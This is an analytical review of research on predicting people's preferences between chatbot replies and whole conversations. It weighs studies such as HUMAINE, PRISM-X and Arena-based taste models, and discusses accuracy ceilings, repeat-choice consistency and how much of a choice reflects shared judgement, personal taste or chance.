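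### Can a majority of replies predict the winner?

Suppose two conversations contain five replies each, and a predictor compares the first replies, then the second replies, and so on. If each comparison independently points to the conversation the person prefers 60% of the time, the chance that at least three of the five do so is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

With 15 replies per conversation, a majority vote over the per-reply predictions would be right 79% of the time. A weak predictor of choices between replies would therefore be a good predictor of choices between whole conversations, if the conversations were long enough.

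The comparisons aren't independent, though. A chatbot that writes too much for Omar in its first reply will probably do so again in its fifth, and a predictor that doesn't know his taste will make the same mistake each time. Suppose that each comparison points to the winner 80% of the time in half of all pairs of conversations, and only 40% of the time in the other half. The average is still 60%, but the majority of five comparisons is right in 94% of the first half and 32% of the second, which is 63% overall. If all five comparisons always agreed, the majority would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single comparison.

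Counting a majority also gives every reply the same weight. Suppose four of chatbot A's replies are each better than B's by 0.5 points, and its fifth is worse by 4 because it invents a train time. A wins four comparisons out of five but loses by 2 points in total. A chatbot can also lose most comparisons but win overall, for example when its questions to the user lead to a much better last reply. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates pairs of conversations in which one contains a single flawed turn, and counts that conversation as worse. Most turns in such a pair would be close to ties. But the labels come from how the pairs were built, so they don't show how heavily people weigh one bad turn.

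Participants in *PRISM-X* didn't weigh every turn equally when they rated a conversation. Technical faults sometimes showed them an error message instead of a reply. An error on the first turn lowered the conversation's rating by about 56 points out of 100, while a later error lowered it by about 9. Errors from the third turn onwards made almost no difference. This is limited evidence about how bad answers affect ratings, because an error message isn't the same as a bad answer, and a first-turn error could stop a conversation from getting started. The effect of later errors may also be underestimated, because they happen mostly in long conversations, which people tend to have with models they like. After the researchers adjusted for how much the model had written, the estimated drop for later errors rose to 16 points.

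*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to the majority rule on recorded conversations between strangers, each lasting 25 minutes or more. The speakers had filled in surveys about how well the conversation went. Three audio models compared short snippets from two recordings, and the recording preferred in more of those comparisons was chosen as the better one. The same models also scored each recording separately. The table shows how often each method picked the more successful of two conversations, on 1,000 pairs with a reasonable gap between them.

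| Audio model | Majority of snippets | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 52.5% | 52.1% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 50.0% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 59.3% | 62.1% |

Picking the longer conversation scored 61.3%, better than any of the majority votes over snippets. A 25-minute recording yields many snippets, so if each one gave independent evidence, even a slight ability to judge them should have produced a high score. Position bias probably explains Phi-4's result, because in direct comparisons it picked the first conversation about 90% of the time. The other two gaps are within the margin of error of about 3 points. The two recordings in a pair also came from different speakers, so nobody chose between them.

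### Fifty thousand votes on conversations

Most of the evidence on choices between whole chatbot conversations comes from HUMAINE, a study run by Prolific. The company sells researchers access to paid participants, so it benefits if models can't replace human judgements. Outsiders also can't check its accuracy figures, because it keeps the conversations private to stop developers training on them.

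In HUMAINE, each participant talks to two unnamed models about whatever they like. They then say which was better on the task, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and ethics, and they pick an overall winner. By June 2026, HUMAINE had 50,769 votes, excluding ties, from 23,707 people in the UK and US, covering 51 models.

To predict the overall winner, Prolific measured the length, structure, hedging and sycophancy of each conversation, had a language model grade its quality, and trained a predictor on the results. The predictor was right about 66% of the time. Several changes to the method made little difference or made the predictions worse.

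| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Tuning, calibration, or dropping the noisiest rating | within half a point |
| Testing on people who weren't in the training data | none |
| Text embeddings in place of the measured features | accuracy of about 59% |
| An LLM judge reading both conversations side by side, including with the person's past reasoning | about one point |
| Sorting people into hidden groups with different tastes | no gain |
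| New features suggested by a language model | 1.4 points lower |

The embeddings probably did badly because they represent a conversation's topic better than its quality. The last row shows how hard it is to explain why someone preferred a conversation. A language model was shown which conversation had won and explained why, and the researchers turned its explanations into features, such as whether the chatbot commits to a recommendation. These features made predictions worse when a model scored the conversations without knowing the winner, because the explanations had sounded convincing only with the winner already known.

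No single quality of a conversation had a large effect on the vote. After adjusting for how good each model was overall, a one-standard-deviation advantage in achieving the user's goal raised a conversation's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The same advantage raised it to 57% for engagement and 53% for sycophancy. Prolific found that the measured quality gap was more than twice as large when there was a clear winner, so most of the wrong predictions are probably on close pairs.

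Prolific describes 66% as a wall, but its test of personal information was weak. The average participant cast about two votes. In the votes it analysed for judging habits, 9,681 people had made at least two comparisons and 2,386 had made at least five, so most participants had no past reasoning to draw on. The company also doesn't report the accuracy of always picking the model with the better overall record. With 51 models of very different quality, that rule might account for much of the 66% accuracy.

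People had consistent voting habits. In about 42% of votes, the overall winner won at least three of the four separate ratings and tied any other. In 41%, it won one or two ratings and tied the rest. In the remaining 17%, at least one rating favoured the loser. Among people with two or more votes, the same detailed pattern recurred 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. Some of this consistency may come from how people fill in forms, since a participant in a hurry can click on the same model five times.

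Demographics explain very little of these habits. Their association with the three patterns was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they accounted for about 1% of the variation in how much people wrote in their comments. Groups can still differ on average. For example, DeepSeek's models rank three or four places higher in the US than in the UK. A slight average difference between Americans and Britons can reorder models that are nearly tied, but it barely helps predict what one American will choose.

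A person's voting history was more useful for predicting whether they would pick a winner at all. Given one decisive vote and one tie, a predictor could tell which was which 56% of the time without this history and 65% to 70% of the time with it. Much of PersonaJudge's gain also seemed to come from "neutral" answers.

### Does 65% of the variance explain 66% accuracy?

A single factor, roughly how much the participant preferred one model overall, explains 65% of the variance in the five answers each person gives. Prolific argues that a predictor working from the conversation can at best recover this overall preference, which makes 65% a natural limit on accuracy. It says the match with the observed accuracy of 66% is "probably not a coincidence".

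The similarity between the two percentages is very likely a coincidence, because they measure different things. The first measures how strongly a person's five answers are correlated, and the second measures how often a predictor names the winner. Suppose every participant tossed a coin and gave all five answers to the same model. One factor would explain 100% of the variance, but nobody could predict the winner more than 50% of the time. If instead the five answers were unrelated, but everyone's overall winner was the model that had written more, one factor would explain only about 20% of the variance, and a predictor that always picked the model that had written more would be right every time.

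Even if the overall judgement did set the limit, the limit wouldn't be 65%. A predictor that knew this judgement exactly would have a correlation of √0.65, or 0.81, with the person's overall preference. If both follow a bell curve centred on zero, the share of pairs on which they favour the same model is

1/2 + arcsin(0.81) / π

which is about 80%. The 65% figure therefore doesn't explain why the predictors stop at 66%. Prolific plans to have people judge the same comparisons twice, which would be a much better way to find out.

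### The same people at both levels

*PRISM-X* comes closer than other studies to isolating the difference between replies and conversations. Each of the 530 participants wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes and ranked them. They did this once each for a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing.

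All four models were versions of Llama. The researchers trained two of them on PRISM ratings, and one of the two also had settings learned from each participant's ratings. The third had a description of the participant in its prompt, and the fourth was the ordinary Llama model. The table gives each model's odds of being the favourite, relative to the ordinary model.

| Model | After the first reply | After the conversation |
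|---|---|---|
| Trained, with personal settings | 1.46 | 1.70 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Ordinary Llama | 1 | 1 |
| Description in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The models finished in the same order for first replies and in the final rankings. The trained models' lead over ordinary Llama may have grown during the conversations, although the margins of error overlap. The personal settings added little at either stage. Their advantage over training on everyone's ratings was borderline significant for first replies and could easily be due to chance in the final rankings.

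Individual participants may have changed favourites even though the overall order stayed the same, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Even for the same conversations, the model a participant rated highest on a scale from 0 to 100 was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. Their favourite after one reply presumably matched their final favourite less often than that, because they read several more replies from every model in between.

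Participants' behaviour was an even poorer guide to their stated favourites. The researchers recorded which model each participant wrote to first after reading the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each model. These measures matched participants' stated favourites only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A predictor trained on clicks or message counts would therefore learn something rather different from preference.

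### Simulated users and real individuals

The researchers also had GPT-4o play the part of each participant. It received the participant's demographic details and their statements about their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave, but not their past choices. In one version, it read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

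*PRISM-X* scores these rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 on average for a random order. A ranking of four models contains six pairs, and pairwise accuracy, the share of those pairs ordered correctly, is (1 + τ) / 2. The third row of the table shows a rule that gives everybody the same ranking, the overall order of the four models. Its figures are calculated from the win rates the researchers estimated for each pair of models.

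| Source of the ranking | Favourite correct | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| The overall order, for everyone | about 31% | about 59% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |

GPT-4o predicted average preferences far better than individual ones. Whether it held its own conversations or read the real ones, the models' overall scores from simulated users had a correlation of at least 0.98 with their scores from real people. But when it held its own conversations, its rankings predicted individual preferences less accurately than using the same ranking for everyone. When it read the real conversations, it did only about two points better than that shared ranking, although the shared ranking has the advantage of using the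 participants' own results.

The accuracy gap between the two versions suggests that a person's real conversations contain useful evidence about their choice. Starting GPT-4o with the participant's real opening message didn't help, so the evidence probably comes from the later messages. But GPT-4o also favoured the model listed first, and more strongly when it held its own conversations. It ranked the first-listed model top in 44.9% of cases and the last-listed model top in 7.2% when it held its own conversations, compared with 33.8% and 15.0% when it read the real ones. Some of the difference in accuracy must come from this bias.

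Its conversations weren't much like the participants' either. It tended to raise standard debating topics such as universal basic income and remote work, while some people wanted to talk about abortion or immigration. It was also much more agreeable, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy, while participants averaged 1.2. When it flattered a model more, the model's next reply became less flattering, the reverse of what happened with people. A newer model with better instructions might do better on all of this.

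GPT-4o predicted only the final rankings. If it had also predicted the same participants' favourites among the first replies, comparing the two scores would show how much harder one task is than the other.

### When the difference isn't about the level

Without a test like that, readers can easily mistake a difference between studies for a difference between replies and conversations. The HUMAINE predictor's 66% accuracy is close to the 64% that non-personal reward models reach on pairs of PRISM replies, and five points above GPT-4o's 61% on conversations in *PRISM-X*. Neither comparison shows that conversations are easier or harder to predict. HUMAINE compares models of very different quality, while the four models in *PRISM-X* are closely related. The HUMAINE predictor was also trained on thousands of HUMAINE votes, and GPT-4o had no such training.

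Length is an example of the problem. On Arena, most people prefer the longer of two otherwise identical replies, but in HUMAINE, the wordier conversation won slightly less often. This doesn't necessarily mean that people like long replies but tire of long conversations, because in *PRISM-X*, where the same people judged both, length helped at both levels. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57 for a first reply and by 1.15 for a whole conversation. The second figure is harder to interpret, because people also talk more to models they already like.

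So the difference between Arena and HUMAINE probably has another cause. Replies in *PRISM-X* averaged only about 300 characters on the first turn, so a longer reply usually contained more information. HUMAINE's newer models may already write more than enough.

The purpose of the conversation also matters. When strangers were chatting, the longer conversation was usually the more successful. Züfle and colleagues also collected 200 calls in which someone booked or changed a flight with a human agent or one of four AI systems. Raters compared the calls, and 65.0% of the time they judged that the agent on the shorter call had done the task better. None of the language models tested as judges did better than always picking the shorter call, and most were close to guessing or below it. Individual raters agreed with the other raters' verdict 84.2% of the time, so people could recognise differences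 between the calls. However, the judges were fairly small models, and the labels are majority votes by people who hadn't made the calls.

### Satisfaction with one reply and with a whole session

In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) predict how satisfied a particular person was with each reply in a conversation. Their 115 participants, mostly students, used a Chinese-language assistant to plan recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study. After each conversation, the participants rated every reply from 1 to 5. They already knew how the conversation had ended, so their ratings of early replies may partly reflect later ones.

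To predict someone's ratings of travel advice, a small model, Qwen3-8B, first reads their rated conversations on the other kinds of task. It writes a summary of how strictly they rate, what separates their 3s from their 4s and their 4s from their 5s, and what they particularly ask for. With this summary in its prompt, it then predicts the person's rating of each new reply. A last step adjusts the predictions to match the spread of the person's past ratings.

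Across 6,474 replies to 90 people, the predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with the real ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best method without personal information. In a smaller test on 20 people, adding the summary raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.30, before any adjustment. The stronger GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.42 with both the summary and the adjustment.

These gains from personal information are clearer than those in most studies of preference pairs, but much of the gain may come from learning how generously each person rates. If Ruth gives nearly everything a 5 and Omar seldom goes above 3, knowing this makes predictions of their ratings much better, but it doesn't help predict which of two replies Omar will prefer, because his strictness lowers both ratings equally. Copying the person's rating of the most similar past reply gave a correlation of 0.33, nearly as high as the full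 method's. To separate taste from generosity, researchers would have to subtract each person's average rating first, or check whether the predictions put the replies that one person rated in the right order.

The full method did do better at finding replies people were unhappy with. Its F1 score, which is higher when a method finds more of these replies and raises fewer false alarms, was 0.37, compared with 0.24 for copying past ratings. About 16% of rated replies were rated 3 or lower, so flagging every reply would give an F1 of about 0.27.

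Wang and colleagues then used the method to compare seven newer chatbots. Each one wrote a single reply at a fixed point in an old conversation, and the evaluator predicted how the original user would have rated it. Every chatbot responded to the same context, as in other per-reply tests. The conversation did not continue after the reply, so a reply was not rated lower if it would have confused the user two messages later.

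They also adapted the approach to whole sessions, using a different dataset with one satisfaction rating per session. On 584 sessions, their best version had a correlation of 0.28 with people's ratings, compared with 0.16 for a plain prompt. The correlation for single replies was higher, at 0.36. The gap could arise because one rating for a whole session combines good and bad moments. It could also arise because the session dataset has different people, a wider range of tasks and no user profiles, or because the researchers changed the method to suit it. AttuneBench uses the same people for both tasks, but a model's scores for ranking replies and for predicting conversation ratings can't be compared directly.

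## How much of a choice is shared judgement, personal taste or chance?

No predictor can always be right about someone who would choose differently on another day. Suppose Omar would pick response A on 60% of occasions if he could judge the same pair again and again without remembering his earlier answers. A predictor that always names A is right 60% of the time, and no other predictor does better. If a person would choose A with probability p, the highest possible accuracy on that pair is

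max(p, 1 − p)

The accuracy ceiling of a test is the average of this figure over all its pairs.

Nobody can observe p directly, but researchers can ask a person to judge the same pair twice. The two choices match if both are A or both are B, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose half the pairs in a test are clear to the person and half are close.

| Pairs | p | Highest possible accuracy | Agreement on repeat |
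|---|---|---|---|
| Clear half | 0.95 | 95% | 90.5% |
| Close half | 0.60 | 60% | 52% |
| All pairs | | 77.5% | about 71% |

The person repeats 71% of their choices, but a predictor could get 77.5% right. The repeat rate is lower because chance affects both of the person's answers, while a predictor can always pick the response the person is more likely to choose. So a model that predicts people's choices better than their earlier choices do may still have room to improve.

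An agreement rate gives only a range for the ceiling on prediction accuracy. If people repeat a share *a* of their choices, the ceiling is between *a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2. It equals *a* when the choice on every pair is either certain or a coin toss, and reaches the upper limit when all pairs are equally uncertain.

### Separating taste from chance

*Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on predicting how preferences are distributed, defines the population's preference for a response as the average of individual people's probabilities of choosing it.

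In the wine stain example, Ruth picks the detailed answer with a probability of 82% and Omar with a probability of 23%. In a population split equally between people like Ruth and people like Omar, the detailed answer wins 52.5% of the time, so a predictor that ignores personal taste can be right at most 52.5% of the time. A predictor that knows each person's taste can be right 79.5% of the time. Shared judgement therefore adds 2.5 points to the 50% expected from guessing, personal taste adds another 27, and the remaining 20.5 points are due to chance.

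Now suppose everyone picks the detailed answer with a probability of 79.5%. The ceiling is the same, but a non-personal predictor can reach it.

People repeat about 68% of their choices in the first population and 67% in the second, so asking them to choose again can't tell the two populations apart. Comparing different people can, because two people picked at random agree 50% of the time in the first population and 67% in the second. The gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other is twice the variance of p across people, so it is zero when everyone has the same taste. No study seems to have measured both kinds of agreement on the same pairs of chatbot replies.

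### When people choose again

The most direct evidence on repeated choices comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where participants compared a reply that used their personal memories with one that didn't. Ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response as before in 51 pairs, or 68%. By the formula above, that puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%.

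The 68% comes from only 75 repeated comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 11 points. It may also be too low for a test without ties, because participants could answer "about the same", and anyone who did so the second time presumably counted as having changed their mind. In the main data, 18% of judgements were ties. If 13 of the 75 repeats were ties too, people picked the same response in 51 of the other 62, or 82%. But some participants may have remembered their answers after only three days, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

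People repeated 74% of the choices they had marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". You would expect people to repeat stronger preferences more often, but this gap could be due to chance.

A reward model trained in the same study scored 72.8% on pairs with a clear preference, compared with 59.6% for an LLM judge. The reward model's score is close to the 74% repeat rate for such pairs, but there may still be room to improve, because that repeat rate allows an accuracy of up to 85%. The reward model's predictions depend on how a reply uses the person's memories, but its weights are the same for everyone. Some of any further improvement could therefore come from modelling personal taste, and some from modelling shared judgement better.

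In a related task in *DRACULA* (2026), computer scientists ticked the steps they wanted an AI research assistant to take when writing a report. Five months later, 18 of them did this again for four of their old questions. Their new selections predicted their old ones with an F1 score of 0.672, averaged over ticked and unticked steps. GPT-5, given their other past selections, scored 0.664. Guessing scores about 0.5.

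If a model predicts a person's choices only as well as the person's own second answers do, that doesn't mean it has reached the ceiling, for the reason in the table above. The individual scores are more informative. People's agreement with themselves ranged from 0.43 to 0.95, and GPT-5 did poorly on some of the most consistent people, so they, at least, had stable preferences that it missed.

Some people also had reasons for changing their choices. One no longer wanted a step explaining why models hallucinate, because they had become more interested in solutions. Another dropped some basic definitions that they had wanted for their readers. A predictor with information about these changes could have got both right. What counts as chance therefore depends on the information the predictor has, and a ceiling calculated from repeated choices applies only to predictors without information about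 what changed.

### Are these preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often produce a judgement without having a preference. They found 683 cases in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly identical replies to nearly identical messages. In 136 of these (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

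They then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the message, model and reply were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the content gave the person no basis for a preference. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

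These proportions describe only ratings that had changed by 15 points, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that the typical annotator gave conflicting ratings in more than half of their repeated cases. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%, unless a few consistent people supplied most of the cases or the calculation for the typical annotator left out people without any conflicts.

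A person's ratings can also change without their choice changing. Ruth may rate everything 20 points higher on a good day and still prefer the same reply. PRISM participants also rated opening replies side by side, so a participant could have rated the same greeting 100 next to three poor replies and 10 next to three better ones.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people read pairs of AI responses, picked the better one and then explained their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, presented as their choice. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

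This is good evidence that people's explanations can be unreliable, which matters for methods that learn from explanations, but it is weaker evidence that people's choices are random. The explanation page didn't show the two responses side by side, so people had to remember the text to notice the swap, and some may have noticed it but trusted the page. Some explanations matched the original choice. Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again, and a person could miss the swap yet pick the same response every time they saw both.

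Average preferences can be stable even when individual choices are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), in which people compared replies containing advertisements, repeatedly split its judgements into random halves and estimated average preferences from each. The two sets of estimates agreed closely, with a reliability of at least 0.966. If everyone chose A with a probability of 60%, each person would make the same choice twice only 52% of the time, but the share choosing A among 1,000 people would nearly always fall between 57% and 63%. A reliable benchmark ranking therefore indicates very little about the maximum accuracy of individual predictions.

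### Can 59 votes reveal a personal ranking?

Gârbacea and colleagues made the strongest claim that individuals differ from the average, based on low correlations between 115 Arena users' personal rankings and the overall ranking. The correlations averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings (95% interval 0.39 to 0.48) and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores (−0.01 to 0.10).

A rough calculation shows how low the correlation would be if everyone had the same taste. The average user's 59 votes, spread over 20 models, give each model about six comparisons. Suppose the models' true win rates, the same for every user, have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so most lie between 20% and 80%. With six comparisons, chance adds an error of about 20 points to each model's win rate, which is more than the real differences between models. The expected correlation between one user's ranking and the true one is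 roughly

√(15² / (15² + 20²)) = 0.6

For a user with 25 votes, the fewest in the study, the error is about 30 points and the correlation is 0.45. Ties and uneven opponents would lower both figures further. The Elo result of 0.43 is therefore about what we would see if all 115 people had identical tastes. Their tastes may well differ, but we can't infer that from this correlation.

The Bradley-Terry result needs another explanation. Both methods used the same votes, and Elo gave a correlation of 0.43 with the overall ranking, so the votes must contain some information about that ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry captures individual preferences that Elo smooths towards the aggregate. But a user's Elo ratings start equal and change only with that user's votes, so they aren't adjusted towards everyone else's ranking.

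A more likely cause is that the Bradley-Terry model is hard to fit to so few votes. If a model has won all its comparisons, no finite score fits best, because a higher score always makes those wins more probable. The fitting software still has to stop at some finite score, and a model with one lucky win can end up above a model that won nine out of ten. An evenly matched model with three comparisons has a 25% chance of winning or losing all of them. Elo moves a model only 16 points after one win against an equal opponent, so models with few votes stay near the middle.

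Even so, a noisy ranking should usually put frequent winners above frequent losers, so a correlation as low as 0.04 is surprising. A problem with the fit or the score processing may explain it. Either way, the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 is better evidence about the two methods than about people.

Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted personal rankings from the subjects users asked about and how they wrote. Compared with giving everyone the average ranking, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. But they tested on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose the design of their neural networks, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

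Splitting each user's votes in half would be a better test of personal taste. If a ranking built from one half predicted the other half better than the overall ranking did, the difference would have to come from something specific to that user, such as their taste or the subjects they ask about.

### Estimating tastes from anonymous votes

Fradkin and colleagues avoid ranking models separately for each person. Their estimates of how tastes vary come from a formula for how much user u values a response:

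V_u = β_u · x + δ − a_u × L(s)

Here x lists features such as length and emoji, β_u is the user's taste for each feature, and δ is the general appeal of the model that wrote the response. L(s) is the penalty for an accuracy score of s out of 10, and a_u is how much the user cares about accuracy. Both β_u and a_u also vary with the prompt. The difference between two responses' values determines how likely the user is to choose each one, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, but the user can also reject both.

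The table uses their estimates to show the chance that a user will prefer a response with a certain feature to an otherwise identical one without it, depending on the user's taste for that feature.

| Feature | One standard deviation below average | Average taste | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer by one standard deviation | 52% | 60% | 67% |
| Contains emoji | 29% | 52% | 75% |
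| Contains a table | 35% | 54% | 72% |
| Contains a link | 17% | 49% | 81% |

Most users lean the same way on length and differ mainly in how strongly, but they are split on emoji, which an estimated 46% dislike. Accuracy affects choices most when one response is poor. An average user picks a response scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 73% of the time. When the scores are 10 and 7, even a user who cares more about accuracy than 75% of users do picks the more accurate response only 61% of the time.

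### What personal tastes would be worth

Fradkin and colleagues simulate a service that picks one of ten models' replies. Its pick beats the reply from the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of the time when the service isn't given the user's tastes and 65% when it is. These figures measure how often the chosen reply wins, not how accurately the service predicts choices, so the 65% isn't comparable with a reward model's 64% accuracy on PRISM.

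The prompt-only service returns Gemini's own reply for 61% of prompts, and each of those counts as half a win. When it switches to another model, it wins 59% of the time. The service that has information about the user wins 71% of the time when it switches. Some of its advantage comes from having ten replies to choose from, since it still wins 61% of the time when all ten come from Gemini.

A real service would have to learn tastes from choices. In the simulation, learning from 10 choices closes 29% of the utility gap between the two services, and learning from 40 closes 58%. With 40 choices, the service wins 60% of the time, but it would win only 54% of the time if it had to pick a model before seeing any replies.

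### What the estimates owe to assumptions

Arena links some votes to the same person, mostly within one sitting, but Fradkin and colleagues didn't use these links.

Anonymous votes can reveal differences in taste. Suppose half of users love emoji and half hate them, so that emoji add 2 points of utility for one half and subtract 2 for the other. A response with emoji then wins 50% of the time against an otherwise equal response without them, just as it would if nobody cared about emoji. If the response with emoji is also better in some other way, worth 1 point to everyone, it wins 73% of the time when nobody cares about emoji but only 61% when users are divided, because their feelings about emoji already decide most of their choices. The smaller effect of the improvement is the evidence that tastes differ.

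But this works only if the formula correctly describes how each person responds to an improvement. The votes could look the same if people were less sensitive to quality when a response contained emoji. In a related result, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when people differ, no number of anonymous votes can reveal the average of their scores. They also show that two votes from each person are enough for an approximate correction.

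Fradkin and colleagues assume that each taste follows a bell curve, so the 46% who dislike emoji and the 9% who prefer shorter responses are the parts of those curves below zero, not counts of users. The figure of 16% who give accuracy no weight depends on the main model's assumption that nobody prefers mistakes. In a version without that assumption, which fits about equally well, 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. A third version, with three types of user, fits better, and in it 35% of users give accuracy a weight near zero. The earlier estimate that 22% prefer low accuracy to middling accuracy comes from another version, and the main model assumes that nobody has that preference.

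The simulated win rates hardly change between these distributions of concern for accuracy. They depend much more on the assumption that a person's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next, which anonymous votes can't test. If only half the variance in taste for emoji came from lasting differences between people, the standard deviation that past choices could reveal would fall from 0.99 to 0.70.

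Accounting for differences in taste also improves the model's predictions of anonymous votes only slightly. Letting concern for accuracy vary between people improved the log loss on 12,921 test votes by about 0.003 per vote. The differences could still be large, because a prediction for an unknown voter has to average over everyone's tastes.

### Is there little taste to find, or do methods miss it?

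Personal information usually makes predictions only slightly more accurate. One explanation is that people have few stable tastes in chatbot replies beyond the ones they share. Another is that stable individual tastes exist, but current data and methods fail to detect them. A possibility between these two is that people may have stable preferences about particular responses that don't follow from any general taste, so their other choices don't help predict those preferences.

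| Explanation | Agreement with oneself, compared with others | Effect of many more past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Little stable taste | About the same | None |
| Methods miss general tastes | Clearly higher | Accuracy rises |
| Tastes are specific to each pair | Clearly higher | Little or none |

The best evidence for the first explanation is Eldagla and colleagues' test on Community Alignment, where personal weights added nothing even for people with more than 200 pairs. Fradkin and colleagues' simulation suggests that 40 choices should already have been useful. These results conflict if Arena users' tastes are as lasting as the simulation assumes and Community Alignment's annotators have similar ones. Both could hold if much of the variation on Arena comes from people wanting different things on different occasions, or if Eldagla and colleagues' features describe style poorly. Applying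 Fradkin and colleagues' explicit features, such as length and emoji, to Community Alignment's linked choices would help settle this.

Other results are hard to explain without some stable taste. In PersonaJudge, an annotator's own examples predicted their judgements better than another annotator's did, even though the models got only about 36% of deviation items right. The effect was larger in *DRACULA*, where GPT-5 scored 0.683 with a person's own past selections and 0.600 with the same number of selections drawn from all users. It scored 0.592 when given only the share of steps each person usually ticked, so people's general willingness to tick boxes doesn't explain the gain. Research interests might explain part of it, because a person's past selections also show what they work on.

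Too few choices could also hide real tastes. If Omar picks the shorter response 60% of the time, there is still about a one in five chance that he will pick the longer one in most of 15 choices. In a version of Fradkin and colleagues' simulation with randomly paired models, the estimated tastes correlated with the true ones at an average of only 0.18 after 5 choices and 0.39 after 40. Most real tests provide fewer than 40 choices.

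Noise does much less harm when a model learns from everyone's choices at once. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the choices used to train a reward model, the model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Errors tend to cancel out across thousands of people, but often not within one person's 15 choices. Pooled models can therefore do well on the same data that is too noisy to learn individual preferences from.

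Research on other kinds of taste shows that people can differ a lot even when accounting for their differences improves predictions only slightly. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) cites earlier work attributing about half of the variation in ratings of facial attractiveness to personal taste. Higashi's model estimated each new person's taste from 20 ratings and predicted their other ratings. For faces, the correlation between predicted and real ratings was 0.622, compared with 0.590 when using the average person's ratings as the prediction. For artworks, the model raised the correlation by 0.092 with 20 ratings per person and by 0.123 with 100.

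Most people preferred figurative art, but an estimated 28% leaned towards abstract works, and that share was much smaller when a different group judged the same works. With faces, people mostly agreed on which qualities were attractive but differed in how much each one mattered to them. Nobody has shown whether preferences between chatbot replies are more like those for faces or those for art. Fradkin and colleagues' estimates suggest that people differ more in how much length matters to them, as with faces, and more in whether they like or dislike emoji, as with art.

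Modest accuracy doesn't show how much of a choice is shared judgement, personal taste or chance. Prolific's 66% accuracy on HUMAINE could be close to the highest possible or far below it, since nobody has reported how often HUMAINE's participants repeat a choice. Community Alignment would be a good dataset for measuring this, because at least ten people have judged each of its shared prompts. Researchers could ask some of them to judge the same responses again after a few months. Suppose they repeated 80% of their choices between two responses but agreed with other people on only 65%. A pooled model could then get at most about 77% right, while the maximum for a personalised model would be between 80% and 89%. If they also repeated only 65% of their own choices, there would be no personal taste for a model to learn.
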